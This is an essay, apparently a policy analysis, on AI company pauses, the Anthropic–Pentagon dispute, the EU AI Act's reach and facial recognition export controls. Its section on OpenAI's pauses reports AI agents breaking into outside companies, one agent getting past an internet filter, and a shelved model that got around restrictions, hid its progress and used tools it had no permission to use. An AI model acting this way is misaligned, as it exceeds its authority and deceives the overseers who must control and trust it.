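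Karnofsky's most persuasive argument is that the promise put Anthropic's staff under pressure to find that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had would have forced the company to slow down or stop. He says they felt the pressure but made no unreasonable judgements. This argument doesn't depend on guessing what rivals would do, and it also applies to governments, since a ministry has a reason not to find a certain level of danger if finding it means shutting down a valuable programme.

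In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he argues that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them makes future agreements harder, both between AI companies and between companies and governments. He calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

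Williams and Freund were rather negative about Anthropic's policy change at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still think an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They add that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

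I find the critics more convincing about trust than about safety. The promise had a wide exception and the company could rewrite it, so it was unlikely to stop a training run that the company's leaders wanted to continue. But many people outside the company believed it would, and they will trust the company's next promise less. Likewise, if a government renounces a technology and later takes the promise back, its rivals may trust its next offer less.

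### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused to drop two other limits. Its terms barred the US Department of Defense from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted its AI suppliers to permit all lawful uses, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

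Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. He said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to attack without human involvement. On surveillance, he argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally bought data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. The department replied that it had no interest in either use, but that a supplier could not dictate its operational decisions.

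President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

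A replacement was available within hours of Trump's order, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an agreement to supply its models for the department's classified networks. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the department's terms for classified work.

OpenAI's terms differed somewhat from the ones Anthropic had refused. Its agreement allowed all lawful purposes, but according to the extracts it published, the Pentagon could not use its models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. This limit adds little to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which is loose and which the Pentagon can change. OpenAI also kept its models on cloud servers, which makes them hard to use in a drone that has lost its radio link. After public criticism, it added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

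OpenAI took over the work and adopted a weaker version of Anthropic's limits. How much risk moved with the contract depends on how the department uses the models on classified networks, which outsiders cannot see. If the department was telling the truth about its plans, Anthropic's refusal prevented neither use, and OpenAI took over mostly ordinary analysis and office work. If it was not, OpenAI's looser wording on weapons could matter a great deal.

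The episode also shows a limit of comparing companies to countries. Anthropic's government could punish it for its restraint, whereas no government has authority over a sovereign country, though a powerful ally might apply similar pressure.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

OpenAI held back because its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July test of their hacking ability. OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, according to Axios. It also suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects so the engineers could work on security, its president, Greg Brockman, said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

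A second pause followed in September. Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure.

At the end of September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model it had planned to release in October. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026), a Chinese news round-up, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model reasoned much better than its predecessors but failed two tests: it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, and it did not tell users clearly what it had done. When testers blocked the normal way to finish a task, it tended to get around restrictions,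 conceal its progress and try tools it had no permission to use.

OpenAI filled much of the gap itself. It released Dots, an agent that keeps working after its user logs off, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. By OpenAI's own figures, Sol nearly equalled Astra, the shelved model, at coding and using a computer, for a fifth of the price. Customers waiting for Astra therefore had little reason to leave. OpenAI gave up one model it could not yet control, which is much less than giving up the activity.

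OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, faster and cheaper versions of its existing flagship, on the same day. 钛媒体's *OpenAI、Anthropic同日模型大战* describes the near-simultaneous launches as a battle between the two companies. According to 9to5Google, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first.

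Some competitors paused too. Anthropic said in a post of 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. It had disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That discovery explains the pause more simply than imitation does. Meta and Google reported similar intrusions by their models in August and September. Companies that discover the same fault at about the same time may all stop to fix it independently, as seems to have happened with the national bans on CFC sprays.

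### From one company's pause to calls for a common rule

In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed a joint slowdown in AI development in three steps, which its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), summarises. Companies would admit outside evaluators with access like that of employees. Democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of development. The United States would seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic took the first step on its own and has since begun working with such evaluators.

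Rivals answered quickly and mostly agreed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the industry needed to pace itself, and Musk also supported the idea. Altman added, in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to start. He said OpenAI already writes a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the work is safe, before certain training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. But he said pacing did not mean stopping. Business Today's *'No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

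On 29 September the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press called an agreement to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures could help outsiders learn what a company is doing. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that expected its rivals to cheat would have little more reason to slow down than before.

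On 30 November, Amodei went further and asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to build its successors, and control over the general pace of development. One proposal would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more powerful model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026).

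Anthropic will voluntarily wait between a sixth and a quarter as long as it wants the law to make every company wait. Some of the gap may be caution about an untested rule, since Amodei suggests that the company could lengthen its wait later. But the gap is also a rough sign of how long a leading company thinks it can hold back while its rivals don't have to.

OpenAI replied within hours with its own proposal. It wants limits on how far AI surpasses people, which would change over time, and it wants companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each new level of capability. It says it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI does not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that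 broke the rules.

Critics suspect a commercial motive. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, but a company can want a common rule for selfish reasons and still be right that it needs one. DuPont supported limits on CFCs out of self-interest, and those limits still helped the ozone layer.

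### Why a six-week pause is a poor test

In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, into January. He said that no incident had caused the decision and that the company wanted better security and more reliable behaviour first. It had moved dozens of technical staff to that work and was moving more than 100 others. Nine months after declining to commit to pausing alone, Anthropic did so voluntarily, though briefly. The delay was also partial, since smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News.

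Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic had gone public only on 19 November, and Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7 per cent when trading opened after the announcement. One morning's price is weak evidence because it can reflect other news, but the shares would more likely have fallen if investors had expected rivals to take much of Anthropic's business.

The episode still provides little evidence about displacement, because Anthropic left rivals almost nothing to take. It went on selling its existing models, so customers had no need to leave. Rivals also knew that it planned to resume in weeks. A large new data centre takes much longer to build, so a competitor could hardly have changed its plans in time to exploit the delay.

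A rival's launch during a pause does not prove that the rival exploited it. If a company pauses for six weeks, and three rivals each release a model every eight weeks on unrelated schedules, each rival has a 75 per cent chance of releasing one during the pause. The chance that at least one does is about 98 per cent, even if none of them reacts to the pause. Observers therefore cannot tell from a few weeks of announcements what the rivals would have released anyway.

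There is better evidence that companies imitate each other, but mostly in measures that don't require them to fall behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one, and by early 2026 eleven companies had done so, according to Williams and Freund. California, New York and the European Union then began to require such documents by law. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Unlike these measures, the delay Anthropic announced in November risked putting it behind, and OpenAI did not announce a matching delay in its reply.

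The Pentagon dispute is a better test of displacement because Anthropic's refusal had no end date and the customer wanted the service immediately. A competitor stepped in within hours. A training pause would be a more useful test if it lasted at least a year, long enough for customers to move and for rivals to change their spending on chips and staff, but no leading company has tried one that long.

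## The EU AI Act: do others adopt its rules, or does the activity move away?

The AI companies that held back in 2026 could not make their rivals do the same. The European Union has more power, because it can set conditions for selling AI to some 450 million people. Its AI Act also applies to foreign companies, which matters because no leading developer has its headquarters in the EU. Supporters hoped that companies would apply the European rules worldwide and that other governments would copy them. Critics feared regulatory leakage, in which companies keep products out of Europe or build them where the rules do not apply. There is some evidence that both have happened, but only to a limited extent.

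### Whom the Act binds

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates most AI according to its use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and most live facial identification by police in public places. Its legal category of "high-risk" AI includes systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place, and systems that keep a medical device or a machine safe. These systems face the strictest duties, as National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains, while most other AI faces few or none.

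The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their makers must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training material. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them for weaknesses, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them from cyberattacks, according to the news site Arab 48 (2026).

The Act covers a foreign company if it puts an AI system or model on the EU market, or if it runs a system abroad and someone uses the output in the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a foreign company that assesses job applicants for European employers. Such a company cannot escape the Act by moving its servers or engineers, and the worst breaches can cost it €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide revenue. But the Act does not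 cover AI used only for military or national security purposes, so it does not limit autonomous weapons.

### Bradford's conditions, applied to AI

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Companies may sell one EU-compliant version of a product everywhere because separate versions would cost more, and other governments may copy the law. Siegmann and Anderljung studied the European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act and tentatively expected both to happen with parts of it. They thought companies were least likely to spread the bans, since a ban removes a product from the European market and leaves no compliant version to sell elsewhere.

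Bradford argued that EU rules spread when the EU has a large market, the capacity to regulate and stricter rules than others. The regulated activity must also be unable to escape the rules by moving elsewhere, and it must be impractical for companies to follow different rules in different markets.

Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU makes up at least 15 per cent of the world AI market. That is enough to keep most global suppliers interested, but a rule spreads only if the same companies also sell elsewhere. EU rules on chemicals spread because chemical companies sell worldwide, while EU rules on metals did not, because metal companies mostly sell in their own region. The markets for many uses that the Act classes as high-risk are also regional. Governments tend to buy AI for border control or welfare benefits from nearby suppliers, and few companies provide credit checks internationally.

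Regulatory capacity means the skill to write workable rules and the power to enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and commission independent evaluations, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. In October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to questions about their safety measures. The questions did not imply that any company had broken the law. The AI Office's powers are still largely untested. The EU looks weaker at writing workable rules, because the technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk duties were late.

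The EU's rules for general-purpose models are stricter than those elsewhere. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) compared the EU with nineteen other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

Crum (2025) explains in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that a target is inelastic if producers cannot easily divert their business away from the regulated market. AI meets this condition fairly well, because a laboratory's European customers stay where they are even if it moves. Siegmann and Anderljung add that demand must also hold up. If the rules made AI much worse or more expensive, Europeans would buy less and companies would have less reason to stay. The Commission expected the 2021 draft to add 6 to 10 per cent to the cost of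 developing a high-risk system, while a study it had commissioned estimated up to 17 per cent. Costs of that size would rarely drive a large company out of Europe, though they could keep a small one from entering.

The most disputed condition is non-divisibility, which means that a company cannot cheaply make a separate version of its product for Europe. Suppose that selling the European version everywhere would lose a company $20 million in sales outside the EU and add $5 million in costs. If maintaining two versions costs $40 million, the company will sell the European version everywhere. If the versions differ only in some documents and settings, and maintaining both costs $3 million, it will make two.

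Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views on whether companies will apply the EU's AI rules outside Europe. In one view, a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply full European documentation only to European customers. In the other, the safety measures in the EU's code for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so a company that follows them in Europe will follow them worldwide.

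Whether companies apply the EU AI Act's duties outside Europe seems to depend on the duty. Securing a model only in Europe would not protect it, because thieves could steal the same model from a server in Texas. Similarly, if a company tests whether a model can help make a biological weapon, the result applies to all the model's customers. But a company can easily send EU regulators a detailed report and publish nothing elsewhere. People outside Europe are therefore more likely to benefit from the Act's security and testing duties than from its disclosure duties.

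### What companies and governments have adopted

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The signatures show that these companies want to stay in the European market. It is hard to tell from them how much the companies changed, because several had already written similar safety policies. But the Act makes those policies harder to abandon. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause by publishing a new version of its policy, whereas a company that stops testing its most powerful models now breaks European law if it keeps selling them in the EU.

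Evidence from a wider group of companies is easy to exaggerate. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies, in which 47 per cent of those citing the Act had headquarters outside the EU. But only 13 per cent of all the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53 per cent of those cited the Act. That makes about 205 companies, of which about 96 were foreign, or 3 per cent of the sample. The article says these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but many probably have one. Microsoft, for example, has its headquarters near Seattle but is bound by the Act because it sells AI in Europe. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* rightly distinguishes this direct legal reach from imitation.

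*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found much less influence. AI companies used the vocabulary of the EU's data protection law in their privacy policies, but only Mistral referred to the AI Act. This is weak evidence that companies ignore the Act's safety rules, because a privacy policy is an unlikely place to mention them.

Few governments have copied the Act closely. The Washington think tank CEPA found that Peru had passed two laws along European lines and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Brazil's Senate approved a risk-based bill in December 2024, but Brazil was still legislating in the summer of 2026. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on high-risk systems that resembles the Act, then delayed its start the following year.

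South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also places extra duties on AI in sensitive fields such as health care and hiring. But it bans no uses of AI, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Korea may also have regulated these fields for its own reasons. Siegmann and Anderljung warned that it is hard to tell whether a government has copied the EU or responded to the same problem.

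California's 2025 law on frontier AI resembles the EU AI Act even less. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and concerns "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Neither has a direct counterpart in the Act, according to research cited by Schwab and colleagues. The law draws more on the safety policies that AI companies wrote for themselves.

In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only 22 per cent of the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI were in binding law. Governments have addressed similar topics and used similar vocabulary far more often than they have imposed duties on the companies that build the models. Alex Engler predicted early on, in a piece for Brookings, that the Act would have global impact but only a limited Brussels effect. His forecast has held up better than the hope that the Act would become a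 world standard.

### What the data protection law did

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the usual example of a successful Brussels effect in technology. Researchers have had longer to measure its effects than those of the AI Act, and they have found companies both applying its rules worldwide and limiting them to Europe.

*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared how 525 popular websites behave for visitors from different countries. On average, the sites made 50.5 per cent fewer connections to tracking companies when visitors came from Germany and Spain than when they came from outside the EU. Only 28 per cent of the sites showed cookie banners in every country. Because the comparison used the same sites throughout, the difference can hardly come from Europeans visiting more private ones. But the method misses any tracking that sites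 stopped worldwide, so it is a better measure of how differently companies treat Europe and other markets than of the law's total effect.

Another study, cited by Siegmann and Anderljung, found that 58 per cent of popular websites let American users both delete their data and take it elsewhere. Companies could extend these rights cheaply, whereas tracking fewer Americans would have cost them advertising revenue. Similarly, in 2026 the AI companies copied each other's safety policies more readily than each other's pauses.

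The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture funding for European and American technology companies before and after the GDPR took effect. They found that European companies had fewer deals and raised less money relative to American ones. The comparison removes the effect of worldwide changes in funding, but it can exaggerate Europe's loss. If an investor moves $10 million from Berlin to Boston, Europe loses $10 million but the gap between Europe and America grows by $20 million. The comparison also does not distinguish money that moved to America from money that nobody invested.

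Another group of economists followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones. Almost any app could have European users, so the economists had no unaffected group for comparison and relied mainly on changes over time. If they are right, many apps vanished for Americans as well as Europeans. This was a loss of products rather than leakage, because nobody moved the activity elsewhere.

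### Withheld products and lost laboratories

Sales move away from Europe when a company withholds a product there but sells it elsewhere. Euronews (2026) describes a GovAI study of 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or blocked 11 per cent of the advanced models in Europe compared with the United States, mainly because of data protection rules. Comparing the same model in two markets measures delay well, but it cannot show which models companies never developed because of the rules. Companies may also blame a law they dislike for a delay with other causes.

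The best-known cases of companies withholding or delaying AI products in Europe also involve laws other than the AI Act. In 2024 Meta withheld from Europe its Llama models that could interpret images, citing unpredictable regulation. It was in dispute with data protection authorities at the time. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until 2025 and blamed the EU's digital competition rules.

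The Act could lead companies and investors to develop AI outside the EU. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that in one year American companies produced 40 large models, Chinese companies 15 and the EU three, and argues that the Act seems designed to widen the gap. But The EU AI Act Newsletter replies that the Act can hardly explain Europe's lag when many of its provisions had not yet taken effect. The prospect of strict rules may have discouraged some investors, but Europe was already behind when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021.

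*Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that a survey by The App Association, a trade group, found that regulation had delayed products at nearly 60 per cent of small European technology companies, compared with 44 per cent of small American ones. The gap of about 16 points is more informative than the 60 per cent, since companies everywhere complain about regulation. But the survey covered regulation in general, and a delay does not show that a product moved abroad.

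The Act also gives developers little reason to leave, because a model built in California must meet the same rules when its maker sells it in Europe. Data protection law can give them more reason, because a European developer has to follow it in all its work with personal data, while an American one can train on Americans' data without it. In November 2026 sixteen European business groups told members of the European Parliament that if the rules made data too hard to use, Europe would have to go on relying on foreign AI, according to ПРАЙМ's *Европа рискует проиграть гонку ИИ из-за собственных законов, пишет FT* (2026). The groups have an interest in looser rules, but their argument fits the GovAI finding that data protection caused most of the delays.

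Some development might even move to Europe. After the American government's dispute with Anthropic, Austria hoped the EU's more predictable law would attract leading AI laboratories. But Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, doubts that regulation can make up for Europe's lack of computing power.

Better evidence on development would come from comparing European start-ups in the Act's high-risk fields, such as hiring software, with those in fields it barely regulates, and then making the same comparison in the United States. If the Act drives development away, start-ups in the high-risk fields should fall behind the others more in Europe than in the United States.

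### The EU postpones its own rules

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. Companies that make high-risk systems for uses such as hiring, education and credit now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of sixteen months, according to National Law Review. Those that build AI into products such as medical devices have until August 2028. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

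Competition with other countries was one argument for the delay. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, wanted to pause the high-risk rules as part of his programme to make Europe more competitive. A CEPA article describes European leaders' fears that the United States would leave them behind after President Trump revoked the previous government's safety requirements. Takshashila's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025) concluded that the influence now seemed to run the other way, with Europe loosening its rules in response to American and Chinese ambitions.

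The proposed delay also had a practical reason. The law firm King & Spalding attributes it to missing standards and guidance, which left companies unsure how to comply. The Commission's original proposal supports this explanation, because the duties would have started soon after the standards were ready, and no later than the present dates. The final law fixed those dates, so companies can wait until December 2027 even if the standards arrive earlier. The EU would probably have needed some delay even without foreign competition, but fear of falling behind made a long one easier to accept.

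The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, as scheduled. Those rules apply mostly to American companies, while European companies bear much of the burden of the high-risk duties. A government worried about its own industry would relax the high-risk duties first. But the lack of standards for the high-risk duties also explains that choice, because makers of general-purpose models already had the code of practice to follow.

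American critics use the competitiveness argument too. Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that the Act's costs could make it harder for the United States to stay ahead of China.

### Harm from AI that the Act does not reach

Losing sales or laboratories hurts the EU, since the Act's stated aims include supporting innovation. But neither loss by itself makes Europeans less safe. If a company withholds a product from the EU, Europeans lose its benefits and avoid most of its risks. If a laboratory moves from Paris to San Francisco, Europe loses jobs and tax revenue, but the laboratory's models must still comply with the Act to be sold in the EU. The Act's main purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and it fails at this only when AI outside its control harms Europeans.

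The Act works through companies that want European customers, so it has little hold over anyone who does not. Losing access to the single market is no threat to a criminal on another continent who uses a cloned voice to defraud a German pensioner. A developer with no business in Europe can publish a powerful model for anyone to download, and copies will reach Europe within hours. Even a company that obeys the Act can cause harm with a model it has not yet put on sale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a similar accident could as easily hit a company in Europe.

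In the earlier formula, the cross-border share s is close to 0 for much of what the Act calls high-risk. Biased hiring software used by an American employer mostly harms people who apply for jobs in America. The EU can therefore protect its own job applicants, borrowers and students without waiting for anyone to copy its law. The share is much higher for models that can carry out cyberattacks, where European rules help mainly if foreign developers apply them to every model they make. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, which the EU could enforce with the least foreign cooperation.

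## Facial recognition and surveillance: banned at home, sold abroad

A ban on facial recognition binds only the city or country that adopts it, and companies can still sell the software everywhere else. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to forbid its police to use the technology, which compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces and returns the closest matches. By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted for similar bans, according to a trade association. Many did so because the software makes more mistakes with people of colour.

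### Searches that moved to the next town

San Francisco tried to prevent evasion of its facial recognition ban. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019), the ordinance covers "any information obtained from" facial recognition as well as the software itself, but does not apply to private companies. Austin, Texas, adopted similar wording in June 2020.

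Officers in both cities asked neighbouring police forces to run facial recognition searches for them despite the bans, MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post. San Francisco's police department admitted to at least five such requests, none of which produced a match. The department said the requests broke the city's rules, but the city did not penalise it. Austin officers received at least 13 sets of results from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. Leander's police had a contract with Clearview AI, a company that has collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites. Austin officers had explicitly requested at least six of the searches, and one detective wrote that his robbery unit had referred him to the Leander officer who ran them.

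Other local laws had gaps. Pittsburgh's ban exempts software that other police forces produce or share, according to The Markup (2021). Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for the ban under protest, told his colleagues that it would not stop facial recognition. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that in New Orleans, which had limited police use of the technology, a private group's cameras scanned for people on a wanted list and alerted officers through an app. Shortly before the Washington Post described the practice, the police said they would suspend it.

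These cases prove that displacement happened, but the documented amount is small. New York's police force, which has no such ban, received 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019. Austin has about a ninth of New York's population, so at the same rate its police would have wanted about 1,100 searches a year. The 13 known searches over some 20 months amount to about eight a year. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be only around 7 per cent of the searches expected without a ban. This estimate is rough, because New York may search unusually often and police reports rarely mention the technology. San Francisco's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, also suspects that officers circulated pictures of suspects in the hope that other forces would search for them. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

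The few searches that moved may have become more dangerous. Clearview's chief executive warned customers that sharing results with untrained people could lead to more mistakes, so the relative risk k in the earlier formula was probably somewhat above 1. The cross-border share s was 1, because the people at risk were still Austin's own suspects. But the ban still seems to have removed most of the risk it targeted, because such a small share of searches moved.

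### Three companies that stopped selling to police

In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, three large technology companies announced voluntary limits on facial recognition within four days. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year, and in 2021 extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress regulated it.

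American police hardly needed any of the three companies. Microsoft said it had not been selling them facial recognition, and most forces that used the technology bought it from specialists such as NEC of Japan, Idemia of France and Clearview. Those specialists kept selling it. The contract that let Leander search faces for Austin was with Clearview. Clearview had no other large business, so a moratorium would have hurt it much more than it hurt Amazon.

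The promises also allowed other sales. In 2023 IBM won a British government contract for a biometrics system that included face matching. The company said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose and would not be used for mass surveillance. A company that gives up a small line of business loses little, and its example puts little pressure on a rival whose whole income depends on that business.

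### What the EU forbids at home and lets companies export

The European Union's AI Act went further than the American companies because it binds every police force and supplier in the EU. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for particular missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A national law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. Police may still use facial recognition to search recorded footage, which the Act classifies as "high-risk".

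Article 5 also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, as Clearview did, or from security cameras. It forbids most software that infers emotions at work or school, and software that deduces traits such as religion or sexual orientation from people's faces or other physical data.

The EU's AI Act does not stop a European company from exporting a banned system. The ban on live identification covers only its use, and the other bans apply to selling or using a system in the EU. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to extend Article 5 to European companies that supply prohibited systems abroad, but the final law left that out. The Brussels effect, through which EU rules spread to other countries, is also unlikely to help, since bans are the rules least likely to spread this way.

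Exports instead fall under the 2021 dual-use regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military or security uses. Companies need a licence to export listed surveillance tools, such as equipment for intercepting phone calls. Facial recognition is not on that list, but it can still fall under Article 5 of the dual-use regulation, which covers unlisted items that customers might use for internal repression or serious violations of human rights.

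Under that provision, a national authority can tell a company that it needs a licence because a customer may intend such a use. Otherwise, the company must notify the authority if its own checks make it "aware" of that intention. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explain that awareness means positive knowledge and that a theoretical risk is not enough. But companies may not avoid finding out, and must examine the customer and watch for warning signs, such as links to a government with a record of repression.

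The product must also count as a surveillance item. Under the guidelines, facial recognition that can analyse stored video may qualify, but only if its makers designed it mainly for watching people covertly. Ordinary video cameras do not qualify, even high-resolution ones that film public places. A company therefore does not need a licence under this provision to sell thousands of cameras to a repressive city government, which can buy the recognition software from another supplier.

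The published figures suggest that the regulation has had little effect on facial recognition. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 320 applications to export surveillance items in 2024, of which 233 concerned telephone interception, 46 software for monitoring communications and 18 software for breaking into devices. That leaves at most 23 for everything else, including facial recognition. Governments issued 293 licences that year and refused 13, so they approved about 96 per cent of the cases they decided. In 2023 they issued 330 and refused 20. A high approval rate does not prove that the controls are lax, since companies may not apply for sales they expect a government to refuse. The small number of applications is more worrying, because it suggests that companies seldom think their facial recognition products need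 a licence.

### European sales to China

European companies had already supplied Chinese authorities before the regulation took effect. Amnesty International's *Out of control* (2020) named Morpho (now part of Idemia), Axis Communications of Sweden and Noldus Information Technology of the Netherlands. Morpho won a contract in 2015 to supply facial recognition equipment to Shanghai's police. Axis sold cameras for Chinese surveillance networks, and Noldus sold software that classifies facial expressions. According to Amnesty, police and other state bodies were among the users of these companies' tools. It also warned that China uses facial recognition to discriminate against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

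Noldus denied that its software was suited to mass surveillance, and a program that reads expressions cannot by itself tell the police who someone is. But Amnesty was also criticising the EU's export rules. It published its report while the EU was revising them, to show that the existing rules did not make companies examine such sales properly. The present rules would still treat the three companies very differently. Axis's cameras would not need a licence, but Morpho's equipment might if its makers had designed it mainly for covert surveillance. So might Noldus's software, though that is harder to imagine.

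In a later investigation, published in 2023, Amnesty reported that Israel's surveillance network in occupied East Jerusalem included cameras made by the Dutch company TKH Security and the Chinese company Hikvision. If TKH's cameras had been unavailable, Hikvision could probably have supplied more of its own.

### Who buys surveillance AI, and from whom

How easily buyers could replace a European or American supplier depends on who else is selling. The most thorough data come from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025). They started with the sources behind a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, then searched the websites and press coverage of thousands of companies. Software picked out possible sales, and research assistants checked them. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 countries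 to 136. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, and the United States was second, with 215.

A raw count can mislead, because a country that buys its robots and drones from China may buy its surveillance systems there for the same reasons. The economists therefore compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies between the same pairs of countries, adjusting for distance and the size of each economy. After allowing for its sales of other technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, though the margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 42 points. American sales showed no such pattern.

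Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of protests and other unrest. A large rise in unrest (one standard deviation) was associated with an increase of 7 to 10 percentage points in the chance of a Chinese deal that year, though the lower estimate is hard to distinguish from zero. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and autocracies did not buy more American surveillance AI in those years.

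But China supplied only part of this market. The study's averages for each importing country make this clear:

| Deals per importing country, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
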